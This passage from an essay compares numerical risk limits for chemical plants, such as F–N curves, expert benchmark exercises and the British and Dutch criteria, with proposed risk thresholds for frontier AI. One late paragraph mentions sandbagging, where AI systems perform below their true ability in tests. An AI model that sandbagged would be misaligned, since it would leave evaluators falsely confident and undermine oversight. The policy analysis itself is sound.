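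Six of the seven teams calculated frequencies, while the seventh only counted how many independent failures each accident would require. The table shows how far apart some of the results were.

| Result | Lowest | Highest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in accidents with a frequency of 10⁻⁵ per year | 20 | 2,000 | 100 |
| Average distance at which individual risk falls to 10⁻⁵ per year | 125 m | 1,310 m | 10 |
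| Average distance at which individual risk falls to 10⁻⁶ per year | 820 m | 1,676 m | 2 |
| Distance at which gas from a burst pressurised tank kills 1% of people | 570 m | 3,800 m | 7 |
| The same for a burst ship's tank | 65 m | 10,000 m | 154 |

Without the most pessimistic team, the range of deaths would be 20 to 200. The teams agreed most closely on the distance for a risk of 10⁻⁶, which is the hard Dutch limit for homes.

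All six F–N curves lay above the Dutch line, which allows 10 deaths at a frequency of 10⁻⁵ per year, so a Dutch authority would have reached the same verdict whichever team it had hired. The British line F(N) = 0.01/N allows 1,000 deaths at that frequency. At that frequency, the highest curve would lie above the British line and the others below it. The Dutch line also makes the disagreement look larger because it is steep. At 10⁻⁵ per year, the lowest curve exceeds the Dutch line by a factor of 4 and the highest by a factor of 40,000.

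Some of the differences came from vague definitions. For the "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, some teams assumed all the ammonia escaped into the open air at once. Others assumed the outer concrete wall would contain it, and one team assumed only 40% of the roof would fail. For the ship's tank, the differences came from a lack of knowledge about what happens when liquid ammonia spills onto water. The teams' estimates of the share that evaporates ranged from 8% to 60%.

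### What the disagreement implies for the error factor

The teams' accident frequencies differed even more. In the first round, their estimates for a break at the unloading arm for road tankers ranged from 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.7 × 10⁻³ per year. The teams had used different failure data, considered different causes, and made different assumptions about the plant, such as the length of a pipe or how often it was in use. The organisers then specified these details of the plant and asked for new estimates.

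The last column of the table gives an error factor calculated from the second-round estimates. The calculation assumes the teams' estimates are random draws from a lognormal distribution and uses the standard deviation of their logarithms.

| Accident | Highest ÷ lowest, first round | Highest ÷ lowest, second round | Implied error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break of a refrigerated pipe | 20,000 | 6 | 3 |
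| Break of the feed pipeline | 42 | 26 | 5 |
| Burst of a pressurised tank | 26 | 33 | 8 |
| Burst of the refrigerated tank | 100 | 50 | 17 |
| Break at the ship's unloading arm | 1,400 | 615 | 60 |
| Burst of a road tanker | 150 | 3,100 | 110 |
| Break at the road tanker's unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 | 230 |

Across all 11 accidents in the comparison, the median error factor is about 9, close to the 10 assumed for the example plant. If the plant kept its median frequency but had each of these 11 error factors in turn, it would pass both the mean rule and the 95th percentile rule in one case and fail both in five. In the other five, the result would depend on the choice of rule, because the plant would pass on the mean and fail on the percentile.

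These error factors are rough because each comes from only five or six estimates, so one unusual team can dominate. For the road tanker's unloading arm, one team considered four causes: a break in the arm, a truck moving off too early, a defective flange and a badly connected flange. Published data existed only for the first, so the team guessed the frequencies of the other three, and its total was 350 times the next highest estimate. Lauridsen and colleagues call this exceptionally pessimistic. It may be, but a team that leaves out a cause for lack of data implicitly gives it a frequency of zero.

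The differences between teams can overstate experts' uncertainty, because the plant's own engineers would have avoided some of the misunderstandings. They can also understate it, because teams that use the same published failure rates can all be wrong in the same direction. The error factors cover only the frequencies, but an F–N curve also depends on the number of deaths.

ASSURANCE compared single values, so it did not test whether each team's error band would have been wide enough. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, reviewed in 1986, in which each team's stated bands were significantly narrower than the differences between the teams. If that is typical, the actual confidence level of one team's upper percentile curve is lower than stated. For example, if a team states an error factor of 4 when 10 would be right, its "95th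 percentile" is only about the 84th.

A regulator could combine several teams' results into one family. If each team states an error factor of 4 and the teams' medians vary with an error factor of 10, the combined error factor is about 15. With the example plant's median, the mean would then be 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, just below the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴, so disagreement among confident teams can bring a plant close to failing even the mean rule.

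The six teams largely agreed on which accidents were most and least likely. This suggests that analysts are better at ranking a plant's hazards than at determining whether the plant meets a numerical limit.

### When inspectors review the same analysis

In a later exercise, the JRC gave reviewers an existing risk analysis instead of asking them to produce their own. *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment* (Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini, 2007) describes how reviewers from nine countries, mostly in Central and Eastern Europe, took the role of safety inspectors for a Hungarian starch factory that stored ethanol and received sulphur dioxide by rail. The reviewers all used the same software and the same calculations of how the gas would spread, but they could change the accident frequencies, release times and toxicity formulas.

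Even so, the reviewers disagreed at least as much as the experts in the earlier exercises. For a collision that releases 54 tonnes of sulphur dioxide from a rail wagon, the reviewers' frequencies averaged about 100 times the original analysis's figure. For a similar release while workers change wagons, the original frequency was 10⁻¹⁰ per year, but four reviewers chose values between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴.

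The consultant who supplied the original frequencies objected that existing data probably could not support some of the reviewers' figures. Some reviewers may have been deliberately cautious because they were acting as inspectors. Their estimates therefore differ partly in caution, not only in beliefs about the plant, so it would be wrong to treat them all as equally likely best estimates.

Agreement between experts could also be misleading, because comparing their results cannot reveal an error in an assumption they all accept. The reviewers paid little attention to the assumption that workers would stop a leak within 20 minutes. When Fabbri and colleagues tried longer times, they found the result much more sensitive to this assumption than to others the reviewers had debated at length.

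### Where the British and Dutch lines came from

The British criterion of 50 deaths once in 5,000 years goes back to a dispute about Canvey Island. Hansard (1978), the record of the British Parliament, reports that two ministers requested a wider investigation in 1976, after a public inquiry into whether to revoke planning permission for an oil refinery. The Safety and Reliability Directorate carried out the investigation for HSE. GlobalSpec's *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, an online edition of a safety handbook, calls it the most comprehensive hazard assessment of non-nuclear installations in the United Kingdom.

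The study appeared in June 1978. The government told Parliament, as recorded in Hansard's *Canvey Island and Thurrock*, that HSE had concluded no plant had to close if the operators made the recommended improvements, and that changes to the proposed new plants would eliminate most of the risk they would add. But the local member of parliament argued in a debate that the same study showed the existing risks to be "unacceptable" (Hansard, 1978). HSE published a second report reviewing the hazards in 1981.

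Ministers at Canvey were therefore deciding what to do about particular existing and proposed plants, not choosing a frequency for the whole country. Closing a working refinery is expensive, so they may have tolerated a higher risk there than they would accept from a new plant on an empty site. HSE turned their decision into a general criterion only later.

It also matters which risk estimates the criterion reflects. An estimate can fall from one report to the next because operators make their plants safer or because analysts replace a cautious assumption with a realistic one. Only the safety improvements reduce the danger to residents, but both changes lower the estimate that a later regulator might adopt as a limit.

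The Dutch line developed alongside the Dutch method of calculation. RIVM dates the country's first quantitative study of hazardous companies to 1981, when analysts examined six sites in the Rijnmond industrial area near Rotterdam. A 1983 study compared the risks of storing, transporting and using LPG, and the first criteria appeared in the LPG policy paper a year later. Officials therefore had calculated risks available when they chose the criteria, but this does not prove that they fitted the criteria to the results.

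Policy documents from 1988 and 1989 show that when the government set the limits, it took into account that a fatal accident would probably also injure people, even though analysts counted only deaths. The government intended to limit each person's risk from all hazardous activities combined to 10⁻⁵ per year, in addition to the limit of 10⁻⁶ for each activity. In practice, authorities assumed that nobody was exposed to more than ten activities and checked only the limit for each one. Later legislation dropped the combined limit.

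### Whether a high percentile counts caution twice

Critics of percentile rules argue that if a government set a line by looking at cautious estimates, the line already allows for uncertainty, and a regulator who compares a high percentile with it allows for the same uncertainty again.

To test the argument, suppose the government accepted a site where the estimated frequency of an accident with 50 deaths was 2 × 10⁻⁴ per year, then made that figure the limit for other sites. How dangerous the first site was depends on what kind of estimate the figure was. The table assumes an error factor of 10.

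| What the estimate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ was | Median of the accepted site | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻³ |
| Mean | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 84th percentile | 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 95th percentile | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

If the estimate was the median, a regulator who now requires the 95th percentile to be below 2 × 10⁻⁴ is ten times stricter than the government was, and the site that provided the standard would fail. If it was a cautious estimate at the 84th percentile, the site was almost identical to the example plant, which fails the 95th percentile rule even though, by this reasoning, the government has already accepted an equally dangerous site.

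The arithmetic supports the critics, but it does not rule out percentiles. A regulator could use the 95th percentile and raise the limit to about 5 × 10⁻⁴, which would preserve the original decision for sites with the same error factor. It could also deliberately demand more safety than the government did in the past, especially from new plants, where safety measures usually cost less. But it should not defend that stricter test as the level of risk society has already accepted.

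The objection is also weaker when a government derives a line from a ceiling on risk rather than from the estimate for an existing site. Such a ceiling limits the risk itself, so it includes no caution from an earlier estimate. The regulator still has to choose a statistic, but does not need to reconstruct how analysts worked decades ago.

The opposite problem arises if analysts become less cautious but the line stays the same. Suppose the accepted site's estimate was five times too high, so that its true frequency was 4 × 10⁻⁵. Once analysts make realistic estimates, a plant with a true frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁴ passes, although it is five times as dangerous as the site the government accepted.

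However, there is little reason to assume that estimates have generally fallen. In the study by Zonneveld and colleagues, the newer Dutch toxicity functions raised more F–N curves than they lowered. Some of the failure data have hardly changed. The data sources that Lauridsen and colleagues list for the ASSURANCE teams include both Canvey reports and the Rijnmond study, which were then about 20 years old.

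A regulator could recalculate the risk at a set of existing sites whenever the method changes and move the line to match. This makes sense if analysts have only removed a safety margin from their estimates, but less sense if they have discovered that a gas is deadlier than they thought, because moving the line would stop the higher estimates from affecting which sites comply. The government that accepted a site might have decided differently had it known how deadly the gas was.

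### The factor of 500 between the two lines

At 50 deaths, the British criterion is 500 times as high as the Dutch limit of 4 × 10⁻⁷ per year. At the example plant, the 95th percentile is only 10 times the median and less than 4 times the mean. The choice of line can therefore matter much more than the choice of statistic.

The next table shows this for plants whose only possible accident kills 50 people and whose error factor is 10. "Depends" means that the verdict varies with whether the median, the mean or the 95th percentile is used.

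| Median frequency per year | Dutch line | British criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 × 10⁻⁸ | passes | passes |
| 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 4 × 10⁻⁷ | depends | passes |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ | fails | passes |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁴ | fails | depends |
| Above 2 × 10⁻⁴ | fails | fails |

Whether the plants in the middle row comply depends entirely on which line is used. The British line, F(N) = 0.01/N, is 10N times as high as the Dutch one, so the two differ by a larger factor for bigger accidents.

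British residents do not necessarily face 500 times the danger, because the two countries calculate their curves differently and the lines differ in legal force. Dutch authorities can depart from the orientation value, and British operators still have the ALARP duty below the criterion.

In *Tolerable or Acceptable*, Ale (2005) compares the Dutch and British systems and warns that identical numbers need not mean the same thing in both countries, because their legal and historical contexts differ so much. Yet Ale finds that the resulting land use and levels of risk are surprisingly similar. A government that copied only the numbers might get very different results. It would be stricter than the Netherlands if it treated the Dutch line as a hard limit, and laxer than Great Britain if it used the British criterion without the ALARP duty.

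## Numeric risk tolerances for AI

AI developers have so far given regulators few risk estimates to compare with an acceptance line. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, usually decide whether to accept a risk by using capability thresholds. These are levels of performance at which a developer has to add safeguards. One might be the ability to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) likewise describes current definitions of intolerable AI risk as largely qualitative or based on capabilities. But a capability is only a rough guide to risk, because the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the system and how well their targets are protected.

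### The proposal to limit risk directly

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) brought the F–N diagram into this debate in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They suggested that companies and regulators define risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm, and showed an F–N diagram as one way to draw such a limit. For example, a threshold might cap, in percentage points, how much a system may increase the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage.

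Koessler and colleagues propose that a company first set a risk threshold. The company would then trace how a capability could lead to harm, estimate the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the threshold, and make that level its capability threshold. Decisions about releasing a model would depend mainly on capability tests, which Koessler and colleagues consider much less uncertain than risk estimates. Until risk estimates improve, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them.

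Anyone who sets such a limit also has to decide what it covers. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American rocket launches, which once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of debris, toxic releases and blast. The industry replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total about the same. A government that gave every AI company or every type of catastrophe its own limit would have to add those limits together to know how much total risk it was allowing. The period matters too, because a limit on harm within 12 months would miss a weapon that takes several years to develop.

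Where AI worsens an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit the increase in risk from a system. Whether the system complies then depends on the baseline. According to Ziosi and colleagues, some developers compare a new model with human performance, others with their own previous model or with competitors' models. Suppose the permitted increase is 10⁻⁴ per year, and 20 successive models each add 5 × 10⁻⁵ to the previous model's risk. Each model passes when compared with the previous one, but together they add 10⁻³. HSE's planning method has the same weakness when a town approves one small housing estate after another.

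### What developers and the European code specify

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the safety frameworks that 12 developers had published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, from 0% for a subject the developer did not mention to 100% for exemplary treatment. Two researchers divided the initial scoring, and two others checked all the scores for consistency. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Scores for defining a risk tolerance were mostly lower.

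| Developer | Score for defining a risk tolerance | How it describes unacceptable harm |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 22% | a list of catastrophic outcomes for each type of risk |
| OpenAI | 16% | death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| xAI | 13% | more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, for misuse only |
| The other nine | below 10% | varies; Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" |

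None of the 12 combined a severity with a probability. OpenAI and xAI have specified points on the horizontal axis of an F–N graph, but not the height of the acceptance line at those points. A framework that defines severe harm as thousands of deaths is compatible with accepting that harm once in a century or once in a million years.

Stelling and colleagues scored only what the documents contain, so a developer could score badly despite careful internal practices, or well despite badly chosen thresholds. Their criteria come from a risk management scheme that several of the same researchers had proposed, so a low score partly shows that a developer has not adopted that scheme. Some of the documents have also changed, including Anthropic's, which was replaced in February 2026. But checking whether a framework states a probability requires little judgement.

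Some developers rate likelihood without giving a probability. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of harms from "low" to "very high", and NVIDIA multiplies scores for likelihood, severity and observability. A regulator cannot plot a rating of "low" on an F–N graph, because readers may take it to mean anything from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million.

European rules also let developers express risk estimates in words. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the code requires developers to apply criteria for accepting risk, but lets them express their estimates as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another suitable form. The code's examples include a rating of "moderate" and a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros.

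The code also requires a safety margin that allows for later improvements in a model's capabilities, tests that miss some of what the model can do, and safeguards that users get around. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave this margin out. An inspector can calculate the margin for a water sample, but a developer whose result is "moderate" has no number to apply one to, so the margin becomes another judgement that outsiders cannot check.

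### From single estimates to families of curves

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* recommends aiming for the upper levels of the hierarchy of uncertainty treatments that the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell proposed in 1996.

| Level | What the analyst provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | a description of the hazard |
| 1 | the worst case for the whole population |
| 2 | a plausible upper limit on the harm to the most exposed groups |
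| 3 | one best estimate, which may be a mean, a median or a mode |
| 4 | one risk curve, which merges chance with lack of knowledge |
| 5 | a family of risk curves |

The capability tests that developers publish fit only on the lowest level of this ladder, because a test score is an input to a risk estimate and contains neither a probability nor an amount of harm.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents a model that goes further. It starts with the risk of various cyberattacks without AI. Experts then estimate how an AI model's performance on security tests would change each step of an attack, and the paper also tries using language models to make these estimates. A Bayesian network, a diagram of events whose probabilities depend on one another, connects the steps. Drawing many samples from the network produces a distribution, and the paper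 reports the proportionate increase in expected harm.

Expected harm is a mean, so a regulator that limited its increase would be applying a mean rule, even if the word "mean" never appeared in the regulation. A proportionate increase also doesn't show the size of the original risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

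Proposals for regulation tend to be less specific about which statistic to compare with the tolerance. *The Role of Risk Modeling* outlines a scheme in which developers estimate the risk, independent experts audit the estimates, and a regulator compares them with a tolerance it set beforehand. The paper does not specify whether the regulator should compare a mean, a percentile or the whole family of curves, although the ladder it recommends ends with the family.

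*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar idea from the AI Futures Project, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. In the project's worked example, the chance of a catastrophe is 75% if three companies develop AI at full speed, and about 40% under the cap. These figures are judgements for an illustrative scenario. Even the lower one is far above any tolerance regulators use in other industries, and other experts would give estimates many thousands of times smaller. A cap would therefore need a rule for combining the assessors' conflicting estimates.

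### Five experts and one limit

Suppose a regulator asks five experts how likely an AI system is to cause a catastrophe in the next year. They answer 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹. The limit is 10⁻³, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. The regulator considers each expert equally likely to be right.

| Statistic | Yearly probability | Against the limit of 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | passes |
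| 80th percentile | 1 × 10⁻³ | passes, exactly at the limit |
| Mean | 2.0 × 10⁻² | fails |
| 95th percentile | 1 × 10⁻¹ | fails |
| Mean without the lowest estimate | 2.5 × 10⁻² | fails |
| Mean without the highest estimate | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | passes |

The median is a tenth of the limit and the mean is 20 times the limit. An analyst who had to report one best estimate could defend either figure, but the system would comply only if the analyst chose the median. The mean is about 200 times the median here, compared with less than three times at the example plant.

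The highest estimate accounts for 99% of the mean, so the verdict depends almost entirely on whether the regulator believes that expert. The mean stays above the limit unless the regulator cuts the expert's weight from 20% to about 0.7%, which would mean claiming to be more than 99% sure that the expert is wrong. The lowest estimate hardly affects the mean, so adding another optimist would change little, but under a mean rule whoever chooses the panel can decide the result by including or excluding one pessimist.

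If the regulator considers the experts equally likely to be right, the law of total probability gives a 2% chance of a catastrophe next year. Someone who finds that figure absurd disagrees with the equal weights and should say so, because switching to the median would hide the disagreement. The median would remain 10⁻⁴ even if the highest estimate were 90%.

The five estimates imply an error factor of roughly 1,500, compared with 230 for the accident on which the ammonia-store teams disagreed most. This is well above the point where the mean of a lognormal distribution becomes a stricter test than its 95th percentile. A lognormal distribution fitted to these estimates would have a mean of almost 3, which is impossible for a probability, so the formulas for the example plant no longer work. A safety margin for 95% confidence would not solve the problem either, because the median would need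 to be below 7 × 10⁻⁷, lower than the most optimistic of the five estimates.

### What carries over from major-hazard regulation

A regulator can avoid some of these difficulties by specifying the statistic along with the limit, as the EPA eventually did at Yucca Mountain. Koessler and colleagues instead account for uncertainty in the limit itself, suggesting that a society more worried about missing a danger than about raising a false alarm should set a lower one. This is reasonable, but the regulator must still choose a statistic. With the five experts, a regulator who lowered the limit to 2 × 10⁻⁴ and used the median would still approve the system, while one who used the mean would stop it even with a limit 15 times higher than the original.

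Fixing the method in advance matters at least as much, because small choices about the panel have large effects. Before anyone gives an estimate, the regulator can choose the experts, decide how to weight them and set the grounds for excluding one. Koessler and colleagues argue that a threshold set beforehand stops companies from deciding afterwards that whatever risk they found is acceptable.

Stelling and colleagues describe a case that shows this concern is realistic. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. The company then released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft thresholds on cybersecurity tests, and the final framework of August 2025 no longer contained them. Outsiders cannot tell whether xAI removed the thresholds because of the results. Stelling and colleagues recommend publishing the reasons for every revision.

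The regulator can also decide beforehand what happens when the statistics conflict. Koessler and colleagues suggest several consequences short of a ban. A company that crosses a threshold could have to run further tests with outside evaluators, or notify its board or the regulator, who might have a veto. For the five experts, a sensible rule might allow only limited release while the regulator finds out why the most pessimistic expert is so worried. If the expert has in mind a particular way of bypassing a safeguard, a test might settle the matter within weeks. No quick test will settle a general belief that such systems are uncontrollable, so in that case the regulator has to decide with the disagreement unresolved.

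Current frameworks do not settle this. Stelling and colleagues scored no developer above 50% on its commitment to stop development when safeguards are inadequate. xAI, for instance, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances, which does not commit it to a shutdown.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Engineers have records of more than 75,000 trials of emergency diesel generators, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes. If the five experts' probabilities stayed constant, the regulator would need 34 years without a catastrophe before the mean fell below the limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm instead. These data could help estimate the risk of frequent events such as cyberattacks, but they would be less informative about a loss of control that has no smaller version.

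The probabilities would not stay constant anyway, because developers replace their models long before such a record could build up. The Department of Energy recalculates the releases from its New Mexico repository about every five years, and the waste and the salt hardly change in between. An estimate for an AI system may be out of date after a few months, especially if the developer adds tools or improves the system after testing. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 developers on their commitment to regular testing. Only Anthropic and Naver scored highly, and seven scored 10% or less. Naver specifies a new evaluation every three months, or earlier if performance rises sixfold.

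Chemical companies also calculate their own risks, but an inspector can visit the site and compare the calculation with the tanks and pipes. AI developers, by contrast, hold most of the evidence about their systems. Governments may know more about terrorists and weaknesses in national infrastructure, so neither side can make a complete estimate alone. Outside assessors only partly solve the problem. Ziosi and colleagues report that in many supposedly external audits, the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results.

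Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing a scenario among several assessors to make it harder for companies to produce low estimates. For a biological attack, one might estimate the effect of AI on the initial idea, another on obtaining the material, and others on growing, preparing and releasing it. None of them would know the final figure their answer led to. This protects against deliberate manipulation, but errors from shared optimism would multiply. If each of five probabilities is too low by a factor of two, their product is too low by a factor of 32.

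Unlike storage tanks, AI systems may also perform below their true ability in tests. *The Role of Risk Modeling* warns of this behaviour, which is known as sandbagging. If it occurs, more testing would make assessors more confident in their risk estimate without improving their knowledge of the risk.

A government could try to avoid disputes between experts by prescribing one calculation, as the Netherlands does for chemical sites. But the Dutch method relies on official failure frequencies for standard pipes and tanks, while a trained AI model has no comparable parts that engineers could test separately. One of the simpler methods researchers have proposed multiplies the probabilities that a capability exists, that someone misuses it and that harm follows, and expresses the result in broad bands. Prescribing such a formula now would make estimates easier to compare, but any error in it would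 affect every developer.

### The case against numeric limits

Because of these difficulties, some critics doubt that numeric limits are useful for AI at all. A number can make a guess look like a measurement, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single score can hide the many ways harm might happen. Some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to express as a frequency, and a limit on deaths could draw attention away from them. Capability thresholds have faults too, but a developer can test whether a model has reached one before releasing it.

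*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that if analysts multiply probability by severity, even a negligible chance of human extinction seems to produce an infinite risk. The product is then useless for comparing systems, because it is infinite whether the probability is 1 in 10 or 1 in a trillion. An F–N curve avoids this by keeping probability and severity separate, so a regulator can limit the probability of extinction without putting a value on extinction.

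Existing lines do not supply that limit, however. If a government extended the British line F(N) = 0.01/N to 8 billion deaths, it would allow human extinction about once in 800 billion years. No analysis could show that an AI system met such a standard. For smaller accidents, other industries do not offer a single figure to copy either. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹, depending on the industry and country.

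The US Navy's submarine safety programme bases certification on tests and measurements that inspectors can verify, and excludes probabilistic risk estimates because nobody can verify them. *The Role of Risk Modeling* argues that the most severe AI risks need similar guarantees, since their probability must be zero, but acknowledges that developers cannot currently provide them. Until they can, a government that required such guarantees would in effect be banning any system that might cause such harm. Supporters of this requirement have a coherent position, but they should defend it as a ban.

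A government that permits AI systems accepts some probability of harm, even if no one writes it down. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue that companies already make such trade-offs implicitly each time they release a model. Stating a tolerance at least allows others to object to it. If a system exceeded the limit on every reasonable statistic, it would be hard to defend, and the limit would be useful even with very rough estimates.

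The argument is weaker when the result depends on one expert's opinion, and Koessler and colleagues are right that in that case a threshold should only inform the decision. But an advisory threshold may not stay advisory. The Dutch government intended its orientation value as one consideration among several, but many local authorities came to treat it as a pass mark.
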